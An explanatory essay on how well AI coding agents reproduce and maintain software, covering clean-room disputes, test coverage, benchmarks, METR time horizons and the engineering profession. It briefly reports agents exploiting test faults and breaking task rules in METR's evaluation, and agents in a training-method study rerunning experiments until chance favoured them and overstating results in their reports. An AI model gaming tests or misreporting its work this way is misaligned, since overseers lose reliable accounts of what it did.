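Memory is also why people disagree about calling these programs clean-room implementations. Developers use a traditional clean room so they can show that any similarities between their program and the original didn't come from copying. Carlini called his C compiler a clean-room implementation because his agents had no internet access. But the model had very probably seen other C compilers' code in training, so cutting off the internet doesn't provide the same assurance.

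The E2E-SWE results show that isolating agents while they work doesn't guarantee an independent result. Those agents also worked offline from a written description, as the second team in a clean room would, but a few of their programs still consisted almost entirely of code found in the original.

This point was central to the dispute over chardet, the Python library that Claude rewrote. Corbet (2026) explains in *The relicensing of chardet* that the original author, Mark Pilgrim, had released the library under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to keep the same licence. The maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had wanted for years to change the licence, partly because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. In March 2026 he released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

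When Pilgrim objected that the rewrite was not done in a clean room, Blanchard argued that a clean room is only "a means to an end" and that there are other ways to show independence. He had started from an empty folder and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. A comparison tool found almost no similarity between the new version and earlier ones. But Corbet notes, as Willison had before him, that Claude did read some of the old source code at one point.

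Corbet also doubts that low similarity settles the matter. If someone had a model translate chardet into Lisp, a very different language, the two versions would share little text, yet most people would say that one derived from the other. Like the overlap test and the forced change of language, measuring similarity can detect copied text but not copied logic.

Whether copied logic matters is partly a legal question, and the law may be more lenient than the phrase "clean room" suggests. Copyright generally protects how a program is written, but not the ideas behind it. Later in March, Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current version of the LGPL, said he saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use that licence. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he pointed out that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected material from the old versions in the new one. Fontana said this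 was not legal advice, and no court has ruled on the case. His argument also depends on the particular code Claude wrote for chardet. A program that shares 98% of its code with the original would be much harder to defend, even if the agent that wrote it never went online.

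## What can be wrong with a program that passes its tests?

A program can pass every test and still be wrong, slow, insecure or hard to change, even when the agent that wrote it neither remembered nor copied the original code. How much a pass shows depends on what the tests check and how thoroughly they check it.

### Why tests don't pin down a program

Suppose a test suite for the cal command checks 1,000 of the 119,988 months that cal can print. A copy could print any of the other 118,988 incorrectly and still pass. At least 2¹¹⁸⁹⁸⁸ different behaviours would therefore pass, and only one of them matches the original for every month. Tests could cover every month for cal, but they can't cover every input to a compiler, because the possible inputs are unlimited.

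Tests are still useful because real programs don't go wrong at random. The same few lines of code handle June 1950 and June 1951, so a copy that gets one right will usually get the other right too. A good suite needs at least one test for each kind of input the code handles differently. Line coverage and mutation score are two common ways to measure how close a suite comes to this.

### Line coverage and mutation score

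Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. This code gives the length of February in the modern calendar:

```
if year % 400 == 0:
    return 29
if year % 100 == 0:
    return 28
if year % 4 == 0:
    return 29
return 28
```

A test with the year 2023 runs the three `if` lines and the last line, four of the seven lines, or 57%. Adding tests for 2024, 1900 and 2000 brings coverage to 100%. But a copy that made an exception only for the year 2000, instead of for every year divisible by 400, would pass all four tests and give February 2400 only 28 days. A line also counts as covered even if no test checks its result.

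To calculate a mutation score, testers make faulty versions of a correct program, each with one small fault, and measure the share that fail at least one test. A faulty version is called a mutant, and a test that fails on it "kills" it. Changing the 4 to a 5 in the code above gives February 2024 only 28 days, so the test for 2024 kills that mutant. The other tests kill a mutant whose last line returns 29 and one that gives February 1900 an extra day. But changing 400 to 500 doesn't affect the result for any of the four tested years, because 2000 is divisible by both. The suite has full coverage but kills only three of these four mutants, a score of 75%.

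Some changes have no effect. If the 100 became a 50, the code would still be right for every year, since any year divisible by both 50 and 4 is also divisible by 100. No test could kill that mutant, so testers have to leave such changes out for the score to be fair.

### What a perfect ProgramBench score would leave unknown

For ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues measured line coverage on a sample of 100 programs. Their agents' tests ran 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests, but many of the projects' suites mainly check small parts of the code separately. On 12 projects with a dedicated suite for the program's overall behaviour, the agents' tests averaged 62.2% and the projects' own tests averaged 66.1%.

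Some programs have much lower coverage. The agents' tests ran only 13.0% of the lines in Doxygen, which generates documentation, and 46.7% of the lines in FFmpeg, compared with 59.0% for FFmpeg's own suite. FFmpeg has about 486,000 lines excluding dependencies, so about 259,000 never run during the agents' tests. A copy could leave out any feature that relies only on those lines and still get a perfect score.

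The automatic check for weak tests cut the average share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the team then removed the remaining weak tests. But a test that a dummy program fails can still miss a subtle error.

Tests can also reject good programs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write a test to check one particular change, so the test may fail a different solution that works just as well. This matters less for a copy, which is supposed to match the original's output.

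A perfect score also doesn't show how fast a program runs or how much memory and disk space it uses. These things matter, as the slow code produced by Carlini's C compiler shows. If a copy of FFmpeg were 100 times slower than the original, a video conversion that normally takes ten minutes would take almost 17 hours.

Agents' claims to have made a program faster need checking too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 performance fixes that agents had written and maintainers had accepted. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. For most of the fixes, the new tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown an improvement.

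Tests can also miss security flaws, because they mostly use the kind of input an ordinary user would provide. An attacker might send a video file that is shorter than its stated length, to try to make the program read past the end and expose other data in memory. A copy of FFmpeg with this flaw could pass every test that uses normal files. Writing the copy in Rust would prevent most flaws of this kind, which is partly why Sumner moved Bun to Rust, but a Rust program could still fail to check a password.

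In September 2026, Compagna reported in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* that the agent's code passed the functional tests on 82.1% of a set of real-world coding tasks but the security tests on only 34.1%. So on at least 48% of the tasks, the code worked but was insecure. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figure was at least 50%. Compagna works for Endor Labs, which benefits from such findings because it sells security tools, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

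### Can agents write good tests?

In October, Egashira and colleagues also had agents write tests from the detailed specifications in TestSuiteBench. The researchers made an average of 74 mutants (altered versions) of each of the 165 programs, and each mutant breaks one requirement in the specification. The score counts only tests that the original program passes, because otherwise a test that rejected every program would catch every mutant.

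| Model | Mutants its tests killed | Share of its tests that the original passed | Share of reference tests that its own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

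The better models clearly understood the specifications, because their programs passed most of the reference tests. The tests they wrote themselves were mostly correct but checked too little. For example, one mutant of ast-grep, a code search tool, ignored the second file it was told to search. Opus 5 caught this with a test that used two files, while Sol's tests used only one. Another mutant wrote a script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5 missed it because its test checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands.

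Being able to run the original program hardly helped Sol. With the executable, 98.4% of its tests were valid instead of 94.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol still had to think of the right inputs to try. Egashira and colleagues ran this experiment only on Sol, which wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contain, so a more thorough model might gain more. Raising Sol's reasoning effort from low to extra high helped more, increasing its mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5%.

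These scores probably understate how many ordinary bugs the tests would catch. The team refined the mutants to make them hard to notice, and 73% fail exactly one test in the reference suite, whereas a typical bug might fail dozens. There is also no human score for comparison. The reference suites catch every mutant only because the team discarded any mutant the suites missed.

The models also tend to miss the same faults. Opus 5's tests killed 54% of all the mutants, and adding Sol's and Gemini's tests raised this only to 59%. Having several models test a program may therefore catch few more faults than having one test it.

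This weakness helps explain why agents do best where people have already written the tests. Carlini, Malis and Sumner all had test suites that developers had built up over years. The agents that wrote ProgramBench's tests had the source code to work from. New software comes with neither existing tests nor source code, so agents' testing may limit them more than their programming does.

Tests also go out of date when a program changes. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the new behaviour. If someone changes cal to start each week on Monday, a test that checks only the title "September 1752" will still pass, so an agent that reacts to failures has no reason to improve it.

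### How AI-written programs are organised

Behavioural tests don't measure how easy a program is to understand or change. The ProgramBench programs from May that passed at least 75% of their tests were much shorter than the originals, with fewer files and fewer functions (the named blocks that programmers use to divide up code). Among these, Claude Opus 4.7's programs had a median of 39 functions, compared with 133 in the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's had a median of 10, compared with 63, and their average function was 42 lines long instead of 26.

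A shorter program isn't necessarily worse. Agents often chose Python, which usually needs fewer lines than C or Go. A program in this group could also fail up to a quarter of its tests, so some copies were probably shorter because they lacked features.

Programmers split code into small functions and files so that they can find and change one part without thinking about the rest. An AI maintainer may need this less, because it can read a program of about a thousand lines at once. In August 2025, METR raised the possibility that human coding standards matter less for AI, which has better short-term memory and types faster. METR thought this somewhat unlikely, because good structure seems useful to anyone as a project grows. The argument for ignoring human standards seems much weaker for large projects, because a model can't take in hundreds of thousands of lines at once and so also needs to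 find the right part without reading everything else.

### What happens when agents extend their own code?

One way to test whether AI can work well with AI-written code is to have agents build on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 problems divided into 196 steps. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later steps add support for other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic fixes.

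At each step, the agent gets a description of the new features and its own code from the previous step, but no memory of writing it. It never sees the tests. A step counts as solved only if the program passes the tests for that step and all earlier ones.

Orlanski and colleagues also measure "erosion", the extent to which a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. They score each function by multiplying the number of independent paths through it (roughly the number of decisions it makes plus one) by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total score that comes from functions with more than ten paths.

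Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The big function counts for 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones count for 4 × √25 = 20 each, so the program's erosion is 200 out of 400, or 0.50. If an agent adds a feature by putting 10 more decisions and 44 more lines in the big function, that function counts for 30 × √144 = 360, and erosion rises to 0.64. If the agent instead writes two new functions with 6 paths and 25 lines each, erosion falls to 0.43.

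Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. It also rose in 53% of 473 open-source Python projects, though more slowly. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' runs, twice the open-source average of 0.34. In one problem, Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps.

Newer models have made little progress. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard showed these results in November:

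| Model and reasoning effort | Steps solved | Steps solved, ignoring tests from earlier steps | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 |

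GPT-6 Astra solved only three more steps than the older GPT-5.5. The models in the table passed the core tests, which check features that the description states or shows, on 67% to 74% of the steps, so their low scores don't mainly mean that the code stopped working. Many of the failures came from error handling and from unusual cases that the agent had to work out for itself. An early mistake that the agent never fixes also makes every later step count as unsolved.

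It is unclear how much the messy structure contributed to the failures. Orlanski and colleagues cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 with a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, but the share of steps solved fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. If erosion were the main reason for the failures, cleaner code should have helped.

Bad structure may take longer than eight steps to cause serious trouble. Late in a much larger project, Carlini's agents broke old features when adding new ones. The average cost of a step also more than doubled from the start to the end of a SlopCodeBench problem, though the later steps may have been harder. Giving agents a well-organised human solution to extend at a late step would help show whether the increase came from bad structure or harder steps.

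### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR's finding from August 2025 is now mostly of historical interest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the changes and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects' shared code. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one.

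For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, because they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes they reviewed, all of which their projects had accepted. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, whereas human contributors normally can.

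Current models still score much lower when code quality counts. On Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, Opus 5.5 passes the behavioural tests on 61.8% of tasks, but it also meets the quality standard on only 39.3% of tasks, so about 36% of its working solutions fall short on quality. A language model judges quality, including whether the change is no larger than necessary and fits the existing code. According to Snorkel AI, the best combined score in July was 29.1%, by Claude Fable 5.

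Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) grades solutions against criteria written by the projects' maintainers. A solution that fails an essential requirement gets zero, but others can earn partial credit. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, though because of partial credit these aren't the shares of changes that maintainers would merge. Some criteria test whether an agent looks beyond the request, for example by fixing a reported bug everywhere it occurs.

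Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, doesn't report how human programmers would score. Much of the human code that these projects accepted might not earn full marks either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and its reviewers often found edge cases that the original had missed.

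## What makes a software project complex for an AI?

Size alone does not explain how hard a software project is for an AI to reproduce. Agents translated Bun's half a million lines of code in 11 days, but in September one of the leading models solved only 7% of ProgramBench, where most of the programs have fewer than 10,000 lines. A useful measure of complexity would predict which projects agents will fail to reproduce.

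### Lines of code, edge cases and specifications

The number of lines in the original program is easy to count and is a reasonably good measure of complexity when other things are equal. In the February tests by Li and colleagues, agents with access to the source code did far worse on larger projects. But some lines take much more effort than others. Codex took longer to add PostgreSQL's support for comments on tables than to add most of its support for JSON. The jcc compiler has more than twice as many lines as Carlini's compiler, but the software it has compiled is much less demanding.

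Edge cases, which are inputs that need different treatment from similar ones, come closer to what makes reproduction hard. An agent with the source code can read how cal handles September 1752, while an agent that can only run the program has to think of trying that month. The number of edge cases is the same for both agents, though the second has a much harder job. Nobody can reliably count the edge cases in a large program, because even its developers may not know them all.

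Specification length is an even worse guide to complexity. Verkor's request for a processor was only 219 words, but it named RISC-V, a standard whose documents run to hundreds of pages. A longer specification can also make a project easier. The detailed specifications that Egashira and colleagues wrote for ProgramBench's programs left agents with far less to discover.

### Human working time

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the time horizon, the length of task an AI completes with a given reliability, usually 50%.

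METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and security, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, an agent with a two-hour horizon might succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

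Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

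METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour work week. The length of tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

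The exact time horizon is very uncertain. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the model often exploited faults in the tests or broke a task's rules. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The June tests used an older set of tasks, which METR regarded as unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

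The human times add further uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons.

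Even the trend is hard to interpret, because a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

Human time is also hard to estimate for large projects. Epoch AI's estimate for gotree ranges from 2 to 17 weeks. And tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The real gap may be smaller, since METR didn't measure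 the extrapolated horizons directly and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But horizons are plausibly shorter for real work, because its goals are often less precise than those of METR's tasks.

### Tasks that are cheap to check

METR's figure may be far too low for some kinds of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt argued in April that the horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He thought a factor of well over 100 was plausible, though he had previously expected only about four.

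On such tasks, an agent can write tests, fix whatever fails and repeat for as long as its budget allows. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and the agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time. Without tests, it has a 0.004% chance of getting every step right. If it uses tests to find and fix 99% of its mistakes, its chance rises to about 90%. An agent that could catch and fix all its mistakes could finish a project of any length. Greenblatt therefore expects each doubling of the horizon on these tasks to be easier than the last.

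Checks that are easy to run also help AI companies train their models, because the companies can automatically reward successful attempts. But Greenblatt thinks it matters more whether the agent itself can check its work. He expects agents to do much worse on tasks that the company can score but the agent can't easily check. ProgramBench is a partial example, since its agents can run the original program but never see the tests.

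The chip experiment by Wang and colleagues supports Greenblatt's explanation. Agents that learned which stored value had first gone wrong succeeded more often, by 25 to 47 percentage points, than agents that learned only that an output was wrong. This is better evidence than a comparison of ProgramBench and MirrorCode, because those two also differ in their programs and budgets.

Greenblatt's own trials are harder to assess because he doesn't name the software projects he used, so nobody else can check his estimates. He gave agents two projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years, and judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. The results had bugs, missing features and poor code.

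He also forecast that by the end of 2026, the horizon on reasonably difficult tasks of this kind would reach years or even decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. The Bun translation succeeded at roughly the scale of the 50% forecast, since Sumner estimated that it would have taken three engineers about a year. The PostgreSQL rewrite may be even larger, although a translation tool did the first step.

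Two successes don't establish a 50% horizon, which would require agents to complete half of a representative set of such projects. MirrorCode is the closest thing to such a set, and MINT Research reported in August that Fable 5 scored 64% on it. But the estimate for gotree suggests that at least some of MirrorCode's programs would take a human weeks or months to write, not years. On SWE-Marathon's tasks, which would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, no agent succeeded in more than 30% of attempts in June, though the time limits were short and some of the tasks were not easy to check.

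A rough calculation also suggests the forecast was too high. If the ordinary horizon is now 40 hours, a factor of 20 gives 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Reaching two years would take a factor of 100, and a decade would take a factor of 500. A horizon of a year or more seems possible for ports with source code and excellent tests, but there is little evidence for horizons of decades. The forecast for 90% reliability is hard to check without knowing how long humans would take on more of the projects that agents complete.

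METR researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast is easier to check because it concerned METR's ordinary tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that her median guess in January was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, which she raised to over 100 hours in March. The reported work week falls between the two forecasts.

### Work that splits into parts

One objection to Greenblatt's argument is that his tasks are long only because they contain many short ones. A person who knew little about a compiler project could join for a few days, pick a failing test, see what GCC does with the same code, write a fix and leave. A long succession of such people could produce a working compiler, although it would probably have many bugs that the tests don't cover and be hard to maintain.

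METR already makes this distinction when it chooses tasks. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Similarly, building most of a C compiler might count as a task of a few days, repeated many times. Greenblatt has said that the horizon, measured this way, is reasonably likely to be only a few days, but that agents with such a horizon could still do an enormous amount of useful work.

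Cotra suggests that most very long software projects consist of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because people need to understand the whole project to divide it well. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who know nothing else about it might take two months. A colleague has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a whole team would take, which would give less weight to work that people can share.

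Carlini's compiler project supports the objection. Its agents started each session with no memory of earlier ones, so the project was the work of many temporary workers. They got stuck when they all had to work on compiling the Linux kernel as one undivided task.

Splitting the work isn't enough by itself. An AI copying FFmpeg can work on each video and audio format separately, but the first models tested on ProgramBench did badly on FFmpeg. Without good tests, it is hard to tell which parts are wrong. Easy checks aren't always enough either. Mishra-Sharma's agent could check its model of the early universe against an established program, but each stage depended on the one before, and the result fell short of the target accuracy.

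### The need for new ideas

Reproducing software usually requires few new ideas because someone has already decided what the program should do. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks distinguished the essential difficulty of software, which is working out what a program must do and how its concepts fit together, from the accidental difficulty of expressing that design in a programming language and making it run on a machine.

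Brooks argued that better tools mostly reduce the accidental part. If that part takes up half of all the work, removing it entirely only doubles a programmer's output.

When an agent reproduces existing software, much of the essential work is already done. PostgreSQL's developers spent decades deciding what its queries should return, and an agent can look those decisions up. The copy's behaviour must still be as complex as the original's, including arbitrary rules such as the days missing from cal's calendar. Brooks counted such rules as essential complexity because software has to fit the world around it.

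The amount of essential work left depends on what the agent starts with. An agent with only an executable has to discover the original developers' decisions and design the program's internal structure itself. An agent with the source code can copy both, so most of its remaining work is accidental. The bugs in Bun's Rust version fit this pattern, because most came from code that looks alike in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

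*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study Epoch AI published in October, examines work that does require a new idea. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a better method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on a GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI, and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

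Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers adjusted for slower training and excluded changes outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports made their results sound better than they were.

These results don't show how much of the difficulty came from needing new ideas and how much from having to test them. Testing a training method takes a lot of computing time, and random variation can make a useless method look good. Newer models with prior knowledge of SDPO did better but still fell short of the original results, so implementing the idea was also difficult. The study also covers only one invention.

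Other evidence supports this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Greenblatt's agents achieved far less on an AI research task than on his software projects, making at most as much progress as an expert would in a little over a week. He blames this mainly on their difficulty finding and choosing good ideas.

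Tasks that depend on judgement may be hard even when the agent doesn't need to run expensive experiments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Still, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

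### Where the measures disagree

The measures rank the same projects very differently. Only the last project in this table required a major new idea.

| Project | Lines of code | Estimated human time | Does the work split? | Checks during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gotree | 16,000 | 2 to 17 weeks | Yes, by command | Most of the tests | 2,000 of 2,001 tests passed |
| Carlini's C compiler | 100,000 | Weeks or months | Yes, except for the kernel | Test suites and GCC | 99% passed on most test suites |
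| Bun in Rust | 535,000 | About 3 years | Yes, by file | The full test suite | All tests passed, 19 new bugs |
| FFmpeg on ProgramBench | 486,000 | No estimate | Yes, by format | The original program, but no tests | Models did badly |
| Early-universe model | Not reported | Months or years | Very little | An established program | Within 1%, with a target of 0.1% |
| New training method | Not reported | No estimate | Partly | Costly experiments | 15% of the human gain at best |

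Bun and FFmpeg are about the same size and both divide easily into parts, but the results were very different. Bun's agents had source code, visible tests and a stronger model, so the comparison can't show which advantage mattered most. Estimated human time doesn't explain the results either, since Bun has the longest clear estimate in the table and is the only one of these projects that many people use.

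The checks available to an agent come closer to predicting its results. The early-universe model is a partial exception, because the agent building it could check its work easily but still missed the target. Agents seem to do best when the work splits into parts they can check separately and someone has already made the main decisions.

### Does the meaning of "complex" keep changing?

People impressed by AI's progress often complain that sceptics call a task complex until AI does it, then say it was always routine. Sceptics can reply that each success shows which measure of complexity was wrong. For example, many people thought that beating the world chess champion would require general intelligence, but Deep Blue did it in 1997 and could do little else. Sceptics could reasonably conclude that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence, though it would have been unfair to deny that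 Deep Blue played well.

The same distinction helps with software. People expected browsers to withstand malicious pages, and databases to keep data through a power cut, long before AI wrote either, so it is fair to hold AI-written versions to those standards. But if someone said that unsupervised AI couldn't write a browser engine and then, after AI wrote one, said that only a fast engine counts, they would be changing their claim.

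Enthusiasts also change their standards. Cursor announced a browser whose published code didn't compile, and Verkor called a processor "Linux-capable" though it couldn't run the standard Linux kernel.

A benchmark can add harder tasks without changing its standard. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models, and it has since added longer ones. It still measures task length in human working time, although changing the mix of tasks slightly changes what the time horizon measures.

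Evaluators could avoid the dispute by defining complexity by the decisions an agent has to make without help. Before a trial, they would list every behaviour that the hidden tests require, then cross out any that the supplied code or documents state or that a visible test would check. The number left would be the project's complexity under those conditions.

For example, the days missing from cal's calendar for September 1752 would count if the agent had only the executable and a short manual. They wouldn't count if the manual mentioned them, the agent could read the source code, or the visible tests included that month. The count would stay the same when a better model solved the project, so nobody could change it after seeing the result.

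Evaluators would also need to record how long a skilled person would take with the same materials and tests, because a project with no open decisions can still involve a lot of work. Bun's translation would score high on human time but low on open decisions, while a small ProgramBench utility might do the reverse. Counting open decisions would help little with research, since inventing a training method might involve only one extremely hard open decision.

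This definition can also be tested. If it is right, the same agent will fail more often on projects that leave more decisions open, even when the projects take people equally long. Researchers could give agents the same program several times, documenting more of its behaviour each time. If the success rate hardly changed, the difficulty would have to come from something else.

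## What does this change about skilled software engineering?

In most of the successful projects, agents wrote nearly all the code, but a person decided what to build and how to tell whether it worked. These decisions were a small part of the total work but strongly affected the result. What the projects mean for skilled engineers depends partly on whether later models can make such decisions too.

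### What people did in the successful projects

A person always chose which program to rewrite. Malis had spent years running a very large PostgreSQL deployment, so he wanted a version that was easier to change. Sumner was tired of fixing memory bugs in Bun. An agent could suggest a list of programs worth rewriting, but their reasons came from experience with a particular program and its users.

People also defined what counted as correct. Carlini put most of his effort into tests, while Heumann lost much of a month because he hadn't defined this for his agents.

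Supervision is easier to automate. When Carlini's 16 agents all got stuck on the same bug in their compiler while trying to build the Linux kernel, he thought of using GCC to narrow down which files the compiler was getting wrong. By August, manager agents in EvoX Genesis were dividing up the work on a compiler and sending back bad changes, although people still wrote the specification and started the second phase. Nobody has reported those managers coming up with a method like Carlini's.

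Later models have also taken over some work that used to need technical knowledge. Luu used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to write a program that plays the board game Azul. After about five hours of his time, the program could beat human players, and after about 20 it seemed to be the strongest Azul program. Nearly every suggestion the models made was wrong. When he named a technique from a research paper, they would write something that only looked like it, so he had to learn enough to correct them. Gabriel Cangussu recently used Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to build a program that easily beat Luu's, and this apparently took him much less time. Luu thinks one key difference is that the newer models understand such programs far better.

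Deciding when to stop is only partly a human job. A simple loop like Carlini's can restart an agent that gives up too early, and a harness can stop the work once every test passes. Knowing whether the tests are good enough is harder. The PostgreSQL rewrite had passed all 46,066 test queries by the summer but was still in beta in October.

Checking a model's work may therefore remain a human skill for longer than steering the model. Luu compared ways of testing by having GPT-5.6 Sol write a program for the compression format Zstandard. When he repeated this with GPT-6 Astra, its programs passed all the tests more than 99% of the time whatever method he imposed, at about $1 per program, so he had to switch to harder tasks, such as the document converter Pandoc. Yet he finds that each better model leaves him further from software that simply works, because he takes on more ambitious projects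 and the gap between what a model can build and what it can check without much help keeps growing. This is consistent with TestSuiteBench, in which agents wrote weak tests.

### Competing views of the profession

In his review of Carlini's compiler, Lattner argues that AI is automating implementation, the work of turning a known design into code. He thinks this makes design, judgement and stewardship (looking after software as it changes) more valuable. He writes that agents do well when they can measure success, but that "there is no test suite for an idea that does not exist". He expects AI to take over most rewrites and migrations, and cheaper code to lead to more software instead of fewer programmers, as happened when compilers replaced hand-written assembly. Engineers at his company, Modular, must use AI, and must understand and answer for the code it writes as if they had written it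 themselves.

This view's main weakness is that the line between implementation and design keeps moving. Rašić left every technical decision about his browser to Claude, and Carlini's compiler had its overall structure from the first major change. The compiler's design was conventional, but so is much of the design work companies pay for.

Even if judgement remains a human job, it may employ fewer people. Suppose a program that used to take engineers ten weeks now takes them two. Companies would have to order five times as many programs to keep the same number of engineers busy. Demand for software grew at least that much after compilers arrived, but it may not again.

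Luu thinks one person who tests and measures reasonably well can now take on projects that used to be too large. In a few hours of his own time, he built a tool for matching patterns in text, a faster version of the search program ripgrep, and a version of Rust that builds his projects more quickly. He knew little about any of these fields and estimates that the work would once have taken him a year or more.

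However, these tools only had to work for Luu, who says that making them good enough for other people would take a lot more work. Someone who releases a database also has to spend years dealing with its users' bugs and security problems, and agents have a poor record of extending their own code. Careful builders must also persuade people to trust them. Luu thinks almost all AI rewrites are bad, so a stranger can reasonably assume that a new one is too.

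*The End of Software Engineering* (Cao, 2026), published in June, takes the most radical position. It argues that agents remove the premise on which the discipline rests. Traditional software consists of decisions that people wrote down in advance, but an agent can decide as it goes, write whatever code it needs and then throw the code away. A company would tell an agent to send invoices instead of buying a program to do it. Engineers would become "intent architects" who set goals and audit the results.

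Cao argues that the number of ways a program's parts can interact grows exponentially with the program's size, while a person's ability to reason about them stays the same. A model's ability grows with the computing power used to train it, so he concludes that agents must eventually outperform people.

But models would also struggle if difficulty grew exponentially. If every new part doubled the difficulty, a model with 1,000 times a person's capacity could handle only about ten more parts than a person could, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Engineers manage large programs by designing them so that most parts don't affect one another. Agents benefit from the same designs, which is why they could translate Bun one file at a time.

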